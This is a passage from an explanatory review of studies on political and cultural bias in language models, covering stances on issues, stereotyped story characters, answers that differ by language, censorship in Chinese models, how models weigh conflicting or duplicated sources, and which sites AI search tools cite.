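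Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and, without changing their meaning, reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, this often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries in the survey. A researcher who tried only one order could therefore mistake an effect of the format for a resemblance to a country.

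Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of outcomes, made it choose between them, and reported that it values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues tested this claim by comparing 11 countries. They also found a ranking when they used a scale with no middle option, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time. They used a simpler calculation than Mazeika and colleagues did, but the result still shows that the ranking depended heavily on forcing the model to choose.

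Generalising from a few subjects is also risky. Khan and colleagues point out that the OpenAI models that looked liberal in OpinionQA gave notably conservative answers about religion. In their own tests, a model's answers on one or two cultural dimensions, such as individualism, were little better than chance at predicting how its answers on all six would group countries. The same was true of people's answers, so this is a limit of short questionnaires as well as of models.

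### What holds up in open answers

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed-choice questionnaires as a consistent way to compare many models, though it concedes that they miss the detail of an open answer. It also cites Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction across different questionnaires. In a later report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado accepts that forced choices do not reflect how people normally use these systems. Agreement between questionnaires is only modest support for using them, because most share the format that the critics object to.

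Tests that use ordinary requests provide better support. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 212 political issues and 3,916 ways of asking for writing help, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations between users and chatbots. They combined these into 2.49 million prompts and ran a sample of 636,000 on eight models from late 2024. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, then labelled each response as for, against or neutral. When they compared its labels with human ones, it had almost never confused "for" with "against".

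The models had a clear default stance on most issues, even when the prompt did not ask for a view. GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of those and consistently for or against on the other 111. Some of these stances, such as opposition to domestic violence, are nearly universal, but the model also wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. The eight models were very similar. They differed most on Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen was less critical than the others.

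For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the texts with the views of Democratic and Republican voters. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of them. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposes) to +1 (everyone supports), the average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. But on 10 issues the models were more extreme than the voters of either party, so they did not always match Democratic opinion. Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. The exact distances are uncertain because the voters were volunteers on a website and the 20 issues may not be typical of American politics.

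*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) also tested models with open-ended answers. It measured which arguments eight models included, put first and developed at most length. On all three measures, every model fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the political compass, though the lean was often moderate. Among four well-known commercial models, the share of answers on economic issues that opened with a left-wing argument ranged from 52% (Grok 4) to 61% (GPT-4o). On social issues, 58% to 68% opened with a libertarian argument.

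A left-of-centre lean on American issues therefore appears in questionnaires, requested essays, the choice of arguments and readers' ratings. Even in Röttger and colleagues' rewording experiment, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter throughout. These methods have different weaknesses, so it is unlikely that they all show the same lean by accident. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for all newer models.

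Claims about how far a model leans, or which leans most, are much less certain. Readers in 2025 judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, but it leaned least of the four commercial models in the argument test. The two studies may have used different versions of Grok, and they measured different things. The models also ranked somewhat differently on the argument test's three measures.

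There is stronger evidence that models fail to reproduce differences between groups than that they are closest to Western opinion. Da Silva and colleagues found this failure both in the models' probabilities and in sampled full answers, and it remained when they changed the formulas, though they did not test open-ended answers. Other researchers have also found models closest to Western opinion, but the GlobalOpinionQA result comes from one model in 2023, and Khan and colleagues showed that the format can easily shift answers to the same questions. They recommend that researchers who survey models publish their plans in advance and try to disprove their own results.

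None of these studies explains where the lean comes from. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that training a model to be truthful tends to make it lean left. A developer's instruction to be fair and kind might also lead a model to support same-sex marriage, without anyone intending it to take a party's position. The training text could also contribute. To separate these causes, researchers would need versions of one model that differ in only one stage of training, but commercial developers rarely release them.

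The results also don't carry over to subjects nobody has tested. The voter can't learn from a national study of slant whether a chatbot's answers favour the bus tax. Someone could find out by putting the tax into a few hundred of IssueBench's templates and counting the stances in the answers. They could then compare the counts with the town's own poll.

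## How do models describe groups, public figures and disputed events?

People often ask a chatbot for a story, a summary or an account of what happened, and the answer can leave people out or misdescribe them without taking a position on anything. Researchers mostly look for two faults: erasure, where a group rarely appears, and stereotyping, where it appears only in a few fixed roles. Suppose a teacher in our voter's town asks for a hundred short stories set there. The stories erase bus passengers if no character takes the bus, and stereotype them if twenty characters do and all twenty are out of work. One story can't reveal either fault, because it could reasonably have no passengers, or a single passenger who is out of work.

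### Who appears in the stories

In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues looked for both faults in 500,000 very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. They ran each of 100 prompts 1,000 times on each of five models, and no prompt mentioned race, gender or sexuality. The models were older ones (two versions of ChatGPT, Claude 2, Llama 2 and PaLM 2). An earlier version of the study, *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), dates the stories to between August and November 2023.

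Half of the prompts asked for something like a story about "an American student who excels in science class". The researchers inferred each character's race from the first name, chiefly using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their own race. They counted in fractions, so a John added 0.88 to the total of White characters. Then they computed

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the US population

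A ratio of 1 means a group appears in proportion to its share of the census population. The median ratio for White characters was 1.25 in stories about school and 1.34 in stories about work. For the other racial groups, the medians ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. Women appeared slightly more often than expected, and non-binary characters appeared about a tenth as often as expected.

Names are an imperfect guide to race. If a model always picks common American names such as John and Sarah, this method will count nearly all of its characters as White, even if the model does not connect race with anything in the story. Some of the measured erasure may come from this use of common names.

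The habit can't explain the results from the other half of the prompts, which paired a character in a position of strength with a weaker one. The five models wrote 75,000 stories about a star student who mentors a struggling student, and they gave some names very different roles.

| Name | Times as the star student | Times as the struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
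| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria is the struggling student in about 18% of the stories and the star in 0.5%. In one story by Claude 2, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her first language. Amari, a mostly Black name, is an exception, but only PaLM 2 repeatedly cast an Amari as the star.

The researchers summarise these roles with a subordination ratio, which divides a group's share of the weaker roles by its share of the stronger ones. They write in their abstract that models are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to omit or subordinate minority characters. Figures that large come from particular models and from names strongly tied to one group. For example, the ratio for Latino boys in Claude 2's school stories was about 1,300. The roles also depend on the setting. When the researchers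 counted all names, the median ratio for Asian women was 3.75 in stories about work and 0.45 in stories about school, where they more often had the stronger role.

### Narrow portraits and altered life stories

Models can also tell friendly but narrow stories about a group. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) tested open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with prompts that stated an identity. The models played a person, or spoke to one, in everyday settings such as a doctor's appointment or a meeting with a landlord. Asked where he worked, the "man" played by a Llama model described ten years at a plant that makes heavy machinery. The "queer man" was a librarian at a community centre and stressed how inclusive it was.

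The second answer is not hostile, and many queer men are librarians, but a problem appears across many answers. When Llama 3.1 played queer patients, its text referred to their gender or sexuality 81 percentage points more often than when it played other patients. Gemma 3's queer patients often talked about pronouns, transition and hormone therapy, while its other patients talked about symptoms and appointments. Dhingra cites a similar finding that models write more predictably about minority groups.

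One could argue that realistic stories about queer people should mention discrimination more often, because they do face more of it in some places. Ghosal and colleagues reply that queer people have routine conversations too, and that a constant focus on identity narrows how readers see them. A stronger objection is that a prompt mentioning that somebody is queer may seem to invite an answer about it, whereas a prompt about "a man" contains no such detail. Shieh and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving identity out of their prompts.

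Summaries can also distort what people have said about their own lives. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian et al., 2026) examines summaries of interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. Three small open models summarised each interview five times. One summary described a man's whole life as revolving around addiction and left out his early success at school. Another turned a Black interviewee's account of having had few good experiences with white people into "hatred for white people". Three psychology researchers who read eight of the interviews in full noticed that the summaries often omitted or played down painful events, such as a brother's death.

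The team also added a sentence to the prompt that gave the person's race and gender. All three models then listed self-awareness or personal growth less often among the values of Black men. This is the study's clearest evidence of bias because nothing else, including the interview, had changed. However, many of the differences were small, and eight interviews are too few for firm comparisons between groups.

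It is unclear whether newer models do better. The three studies set different tasks, so comparing them does not reveal a trend, and none tested a leading commercial model from 2026. They do show that open models released in 2024 and 2025 still produced narrow or distorted portrayals. Larger models were not obviously better. In the life-story study, the smallest of the three models wrote the summaries with the fewest stereotypes.

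### The same question in two languages

Researchers study disputed territories and events by comparing a model's answers across languages, as Waight and colleagues did for China, because there is no census to check the answers against. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces a test of this kind called BorderLines, which has 726 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which of the rival countries a territory belongs to. The researchers asked the questions in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 in all.

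Crimea is one of these territories. Russia annexed it in 2014, but most countries still regard it as part of Ukraine. When the question was in Russian, GPT-4 answered "Russia" and added a note about the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. When the question was in Ukrainian, it answered "Ukraine" and added that the annexation was illegal.

Li and colleagues measured this across all the territories that one country clearly controls. Let C be how often the model names that country when the question is in its language, and N how often the model names it when the question is in another claimant's language. Their bias score is

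(C − N) / N

For GPT-4, C was 76.9% and N was 63.2%, for a score of about 0.22. A model whose answers did not depend on the language would score 0. The formula uses who actually controls the land as its reference point, so a good score does not mean the answers are right about who should have it.

Current models usually acknowledge that a question is disputed. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in June 2026 about 21 inventions and discoveries, in twelve languages. Only 4.6% of the nearly 76,000 answers credited one person and left out every rival. But the language affected which rivals appeared. Alexander Popov, whom Russia celebrates as the inventor of the radio, was named in 85% of answers about the radio in Russian and 48% in other languages. Guglielmo Marconi appeared in nearly every answer in every language.

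People who are already famous in English have the same advantage as Marconi. Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers appear in answers almost regardless of the language, so someone who asks in English is likely to see the fewest foreign rivals. Erasure was most common in the dispute over insulin between the well-known Frederick Banting and the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, where 24% of answers credited only one person.

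For more painful history, the differences between languages also depend on the subject. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), answers in all the languages agreed almost perfectly about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania, but answers in Hungarian often differed from the consensus on the population of Transylvania, which Hungary once ruled.

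### How models describe public figures

A description of a politician may favour that person without stating a view. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They first gave a model a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a scale from very negative to very positive. They repeated this for 3,991 people and 19 models, in up to six languages per model.

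Models' descriptions varied with both the prompt language and the developer's home region. American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models mostly described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini described people associated with equality and minority groups more favourably than xAI's Grok did, and Alibaba's model was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's was. Because each model graded its own text, some of these gaps may come from the grading rather than the descriptions.

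Models do not always side with their makers' home governments. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), four models gave their positions on past United Nations resolutions. OpenAI's GPT-5 supported 96% of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States had opposed and China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) had supported, while the Chinese model DeepSeek supported only 36%. If models simply followed their home governments, DeepSeek should have supported more of these resolutions than GPT-5. Some of the resolutions concern broad aims such as reducing poverty, which a model might support without siding with any country.

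### What causes the differences?

Differences in how models describe groups, public figures and disputed events could come from the text available in each language, post-training, legal censorship, or adaptation to the user. Several of these causes could operate at once, so the most useful evidence is a result that only one of them would produce.

There is good evidence that training text differs between languages. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares accounts of three events in Romanian history, including the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940, and notes that each language edition's editors often rely on their own country's historians. A model trained on those articles therefore gets a different account of the same events in each language. Waight and colleagues' experiment with state-scripted news showed that changing the pretraining text can change a model's answers. But the amount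 written about a person does not seem to be the main factor. The odds of naming an inventor were 1.59 times as high in his own language, and still 1.50 times as high after Guey and colleagues adjusted for the length of his Wikipedia article in each language. Wikipedia is a small part of a training corpus, so other text in the language could still be responsible.

Gemini and Grok describe the same people differently even when both are writing in English, so differences between languages can't explain the gap. Post-training might, although the two companies' training corpora may also differ. Comparing one model before and after post-training is a better test. When researchers did this with open models, the models generally favoured their developer's own country only after post-training. However, those tests forced the models to choose between countries, and that format can itself shift the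 answers.

Censorship is easier to recognise because it produces refusals. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested models from China, where the law restricts what chatbots may tell users, and models from elsewhere on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and made more errors. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports refusal rates of 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it.

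The kinds of request that Chinese models refuse also point to censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that the models refused requests that involved organising people much more often than requests that only expressed a political position, even when the planned activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. A shortage of text seems unlikely to produce that pattern. Some of the blocking may come from the service rather than the model's own answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service responded to some sensitive prompts with only an error message, "Content Exists Risk".

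A refusal does not prove censorship. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. But the refusal count across all the models included some answers in which a model only stated that it had no information about the person.

Adaptation to the user is the explanation with the least direct evidence. A model might treat the language of a question as a clue to who is asking and write what that person would like to read. Li and colleagues showed that GPT-4 responds to explicit cues of this kind. Its bias score rose from 0.22 to 0.34 when they had it begin "As a citizen of" the country whose language they were using, and fell to 0.10 when it began "As a UN peacekeeper". As a peacekeeper, it assigned Crimea to Ukraine in both languages. These results do not show that GPT-4 treats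 the language itself as a cue, because differences in training text would also produce different answers. Testing it with English questions from a user who mentions living in Moscow would help to separate the two explanations.

When a model answers differently in two languages, the cause can be hard to identify. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages, while DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests that some Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at English speakers. However, the Chinese questions used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not in mainland China, so the model may have drawn on Taiwanese text or adapted to a reader who seemed Taiwanese. Ko, who is a member of Taiwan's parliament, also scored the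 answers, and an answer could pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty.

### Should answers vary with the audience?

Some variation may help readers. Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian user may benefit from hearing about Popov. Buyl and colleagues argue that what people consider neutral depends on their culture and ideology. They suggest that a range of models with different outlooks could be healthier for democracy than a single standard that a regulator calls neutral.

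In the view of Li and colleagues, a model may reasonably adapt to a reader's cultural norms, but giving people different facts about a territory deepens the divisions between them. This distinction is hard to apply to "Whose is Crimea?", which is partly a question of fact and partly a question of who has a right to the territory. Anyone can check which country controls the peninsula and which governments recognise the annexation. A model could report these facts in the same way in every language and still choose different background details for different readers.

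The language of a question is also a poor guide to what the reader believes or needs. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, and a Ukrainian who asked GPT-4 the BorderLines question in Russian would have read that Crimea belongs to Russia. The reader could not have known from the answer that it changes with the language.

Naming the alternatives in a question makes a model less likely to leave them all out, but this helps only readers who have already heard of them. When Guey and colleagues asked open questions, such as who invented the telephone, 11.2% of answers omitted every rival. When the question named two candidates, 3.1% did.

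## How does a model weigh sources that disagree?

A model's training text often contains several answers to the same question, such as who invented the telephone, and so do the pages that a search returns. Some developers write rules about which sources their models should trust, but training also gives models unwritten preferences for some sources. Researchers have to find these preferences by experiment.

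### What a model recalls

A model answering from memory does not compare sources, so a claim's authority depends on how the training corpus presented it, and in large part on how often. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often facts occurred in a training corpus and tested the model's recall at six points in pretraining. Frequency strongly predicted recall across languages, starting early in pretraining. Common facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons, so an experiment gives better evidence. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) continued the training of existing models on 4,000 short sentences and varied how unevenly the sentences covered two candidate answers. In all nine runs, more exposure to one candidate raised the model's preference for it, although the average effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in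 a Llama model.

A claim can appear often only because many sites copied it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they checked were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. Developers can remove near-identical documents before training, but the usual method misses reworded copies. The researchers had three language models rewrite 200 articles each, and their software, which compares runs of five words, linked none of the rewrites to the originals.

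Agreement among texts can also help the truth, because people who make unrelated mistakes rarely make the same one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another they all followed a consistent false rule. Krestnikov then computed

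share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The largest model in this experiment scored 59% against random errors but 49% against the consistent rule. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions in either case. In a later test, correct answers did slightly better than a false rule of another kind, so consistency does not always protect an error. Krestnikov tried to find the mechanism but could not, and these models are tiny by commercial standards. If the result does carry over, a dozen different wrong dates for our voter's election would do less harm in a corpus than one wrong date repeated a dozen times.

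A model can also learn which sources to rely on. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed this with made-up names for famous people. The training text included statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two random strings of letters, along with questions and answers about xyz. Statements with one marker always matched the answers, while statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with both markers, but without any questions. When tested, the model relied more on the new statements that carried the reliable marker, even though nothing in the second round of training had rewarded this difference.

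The effect was small but grew with model size. When the reliable marker was right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on the marker than on whether a statement fitted the other evidence, so it also learned some of the trusted source's errors. In a real corpus, a site's name or an encyclopedia's layout might work like such a marker, but the researchers used only artificial data. They also could not explain why a completely new marker did better than the reliable one on one test.

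### How much is a copy worth?

When the system places conflicting pages in the model's input, we can work out what a careful reader should conclude. Suppose the voter asks whether the Sunday bus to the hospital will end. According to the county's page, it will continue, and the county is right about such things 90% of the time. Six websites carry the same article, which reports that the service will end. The article's author is right 60% of the time.

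Before reading anything, the voter considers both outcomes equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A source that is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of its claim by

p / (1 − p)

The county's page gives odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, that the bus will continue. The article gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, that it will end. The other five copies add nothing, because they would contain the same mistake if the author was wrong. Combining the two sources gives odds of 9/1.5, or 6 to 1, that the bus will continue, a probability of about 86%.

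Someone who treats the six copies as independent reports would raise 1.5 to the sixth power and get odds of about 11.4 to 1 that the bus service will end. That outweighs the county's 9 to 1 and reverses the conclusion, giving a 56% chance that the service will end.

Many real reports are only partly independent, as when two journalists attend the same press conference but make their own phone calls afterwards. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact weights for such cases. By their figures, if three reports agree and each is right 65% of the time, the odds that they are right are 6.4 to 1 if they are independent and 1.9 to 1 if they are copies. If the reports' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the odds are 2.9 to 1.

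The wording of the reports may not reveal whether they are copies or independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule that uses only the reports can be right in both cases. A model therefore needs some information about where each report came from.

### Relevance to the question

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that signs of quality that people look for had little effect on how models weighed conflicting web pages. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and turned each into a positive and a negative statement. They searched Google for both statements and kept the most relevant passage from each page. A version of GPT-4 and a Claude model then labelled every passage as supporting yes or no, and the researchers dropped any with differing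 labels. This left 238 questions and 2,208 passages for one of the models they tested.

The researchers then showed a model one passage for each side, told it to use only those two passages, and recorded its answer. A passage's win rate is how often the model sided with it against passages for the other side. Passages whose content closely matched the question won more often in four of the five models, while ease of reading made no difference.

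The researchers also edited the passages to see what would raise the win rate. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in a neutral tone had no effect or made it less persuasive. Adding one line that stated which question the passage was about made it considerably more persuasive, although the line contained no evidence.

Wan and colleagues did not establish why relevance mattered so much. It may be because models learn from question-and-answer exercises in which the passage closest to the question usually contains the right answer. The experiment also removed web addresses and publication dates, so the models often had little information about who had published a passage. All five models tested are now obsolete.

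The instruction to use only the supplied text was meant to keep out the models' own knowledge, which affects the result in ordinary use. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models and found that a suggested answer was more persuasive if the model already considered it likely. That can be sensible, but it also means that a model is more likely to accept a web page's mistake if the same mistake is common in its training corpus. Presentation matters too. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with false statements, such as a wrong capital city. Every model was more likely to follow a false statement when it appeared in a coherent passage instead of a single sentence, typically by 19 percentage points.

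### Official bodies, newspapers and individuals

More recent experiments name the source and keep everything else the same. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on invented people, buildings and events, so that the models could not know the answers already. Each model saw two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and had to choose between them. The researchers measured the preference for a source as

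P(model chooses the table with sources named) − P(model chooses it with no sources named)

A model might choose one of two conflicting tables 50% of the time when neither has a source label, and 65% of the time when that table is attributed to a government office and the other to a social media user. Its preference for the government source is then 15 percentage points.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government bodies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users, and government bodies came first in the combined ranking. All the models preferred a named source of any kind to none, and a newspaper with a large circulation to one with a small circulation. An academic title helped only slightly. Even when the models were given the option to say that the question could not be answered, most still usually chose one of the two tables, although they had no good grounds for choosing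 either.

Claimed expertise also influences models when the answer is wrong. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), researchers added a note to multiple-choice questions that attributed a wrong answer to an expert or to a majority of people. Models gave up a correct answer more often when the note cited an expert, by almost 29 points overall.

In an experiment by Schuster and colleagues, models changed which source they preferred when a table was repeated, but the number of people behind the table had little effect. When two social media users provided identical tables and a government body provided a different one, every model switched from the government's version to the users'. The models also switched when one user's table appeared twice, but they kept their preference for the government when both users' names appeared above a single table.

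Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. In one small model, it cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of the original preferences.

### Can newer models recognise copies?

Metales and colleagues tested four models, two small ones and two from Google's 2025 Gemini range, on 80 false claims about invented people. The models saw news reports of each claim and judged whether it was true. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted.

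| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| The same three, with a note that they are one wire story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three reports in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The copies strongly affected the two small models, and the note identifying the reports as copies made no significant difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could raise its acceptance only slightly. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to endorse every claim. Without it, the model accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, although different wording does not make reports independent. Attributing the copies to Reuters, the Associated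 Press and BBC News instead of invented outlets did not raise acceptance in any of the four models.

Larger and more recent models often distinguish a repeated report from a separate observation. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short scenarios in which messengers passed on conflicting observations. For one mid-sized Qwen model, repeating a report changed the share of choices by 2 points, and having a second person pass on the same observation changed it by 6. Replacing the shared observation with two separate ones changed it by 59 points. In the same test, separate observations changed the share by 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 points for GPT-6 Sol.

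A model that can identify the better source may not use that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues gave one source a record of seven correct reports out of eight and its rival a record of four out of eight, then swapped the records. Both GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B could identify the source with the better record almost every time, but the swap reversed all of GPT-6 Sol's choices and none of Qwen's.

One clinical trial can produce several papers, which a model may wrongly count as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave GPT-5.5 a paper about a migraine drug, followed by either a later analysis of the same trial or a paper on a separate trial. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 identified the separate trial all ten times, but when asked to weigh the evidence, it counted the later analysis as independent confirmation all five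 times. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. Telling GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial removed the error on both of the other topics where the researchers tried this, but they tested few topics and the results for other models were mixed.

Instructing a model to count each source only once can also make its estimates less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and both followed it exactly. Both models' estimates got worse when several reports from one source contained separate errors and so deserved separate weight. Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates also got worse in that situation but improved when the reports were true copies.

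### When the author's identity changes the verdict

A model can judge the same text differently depending on who it is told wrote it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 subjects, including vaccines, climate and Taiwan. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, once with no stated author and nine times with different ones, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The stated authors were either people, described only by nationality, or other AI models.

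When no author was named, average agreement between every pair of models was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the scores of all four models, and DeepSeek's fell the most, by about 6 points. On international relations, DeepSeek's average fell by 24 points and Grok's by 14. DeepSeek scored one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. DeepSeek wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

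That explanation suggests that the model was rating how well the opinion suited the author rather than the argument itself. Other cases fit this reading. For example, Grok gave 95% to a statement in favour of universal public healthcare when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to a person from the United States. Germani and Spitale infer that the models treat people as sharing their government's position. If so, dissidents would be at a particular disadvantage, because by definition they disagree with their government. But the large effects came mainly from political subjects, and the researchers did not test whether they also occur when models write answers from web pages.

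### Models' ratings of news outlets

Yang and Menczer (2025), cited by Schuster and colleagues, studied source authority more directly by asking a model how credible a source is. Researchers can then compare a model's ratings of news outlets with experts' ratings. Even close agreement would leave some doubt, because a single score covers both an outlet's best and its worst reporting.

Such ratings also don't reliably show how a model uses a page. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models to choose the more credible of two sources and compared the replies with the models' earlier choices between conflicting tables. The stated preference was stronger and in the same direction in 139 of 195 comparisons, and was the opposite in 38. Wan and colleagues found little relationship between how convincing a model rated a passage and how often it sided with that passage. A user who asks a chatbot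 whether a newspaper is trustworthy therefore learns little about how much the chatbot's answers rely on it. Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* also warns that apparent agreement between models and experts may encourage people to leave the judging to models.

### When is deference to official sources sound?

How much a model should defer to a source depends on the subject. A personal blog may be a good source on cooking but a poor one on medicine. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scores six types of publication, such as official institutions, research papers and blogs, in each of ten subject areas. Panels of ten specialists per area checked the scores and largely agreed with them. Official bodies deserve the most deference when they create the fact in question, as an election office does when it sets polling hours, or when they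 have data and expertise that individuals lack.

Institutions have a weaker claim to trust when the question concerns their own conduct. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture an institution and that institutions tend to reproduce inequalities of race and gender. They argue that people from marginalised groups can be more credible on those subjects than the official account, which may drown them out.

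A model that always ranks official bodies above individuals can favor the less likely account. Suppose the transit office says on its website that the Sunday bus to the hospital usually runs on time, and six passengers write that it usually doesn't. If each passenger is right 60% of the time and reports separate experiences, together they give odds of 11.4 to 1 that the bus usually runs late. That narrowly outweighs a source that is right 90% of the time, and the office is probably less reliable than that about its own punctuality. If the office is right 70% of the time, its claim gives odds of only 2.3 to 1 that the bus usually runs on time, so the passengers' account is almost five times as likely to be correct.

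But a model that only counted posts would be easily misled, since five of the six passengers might be repeating what the sixth wrote. To weigh the posts properly, it would have to consider which passengers had waited at the stop. The experiments on source preference do not show whether models do this. The individuals in Schuster and colleagues' study were only names or usernames, with no indication of whether they had seen what they reported.

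## Which sites do AI search tools cite, and do the citations hold up?

In the experiments on conflicting sources, researchers chose which pages to give the model, but an AI search tool, such as ChatGPT with search or Google's AI Overviews, has to find its own. A reliable page can't improve an answer if the tool never finds it, so a source's authority also depends on how the tool searches.

### From a question to a citation

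AI search tools generally work in four steps. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search index, which is a stored and sorted copy of part of the web, returns a list of pages for each query. The model reads some of those pages and writes an answer. Finally, it links to a few of the pages as citations.

Any step can keep a page from being cited. Suppose our voter asks a chatbot about the race for mayor. If the model searches for polls, it will probably miss the page where the bus driver sets out a plan for Sunday services. If it searches for the candidates' policies, the search engine may not have indexed that page, or may rank it below the ones the model reads. The model may also read the page but cite a newspaper instead.

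In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five AI models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races in the US midterm elections, every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model for each race and day. The question was open-ended, so each model had to decide what a voter needs to know.

The models searched for different things. Claude looked for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini hardly ever looked for polls and concentrated on positions, while Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote.

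The models also cited different kinds of site. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news, and most of the rest were to Wikipedia and polls. Claude almost never cited a government or campaign site. Among news outlets, GPT cited the Associated Press most, Claude cited Yahoo most, Gemini cited PBS most and Grok cited the New York Times most. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on election results, more often than any site that averages polls.

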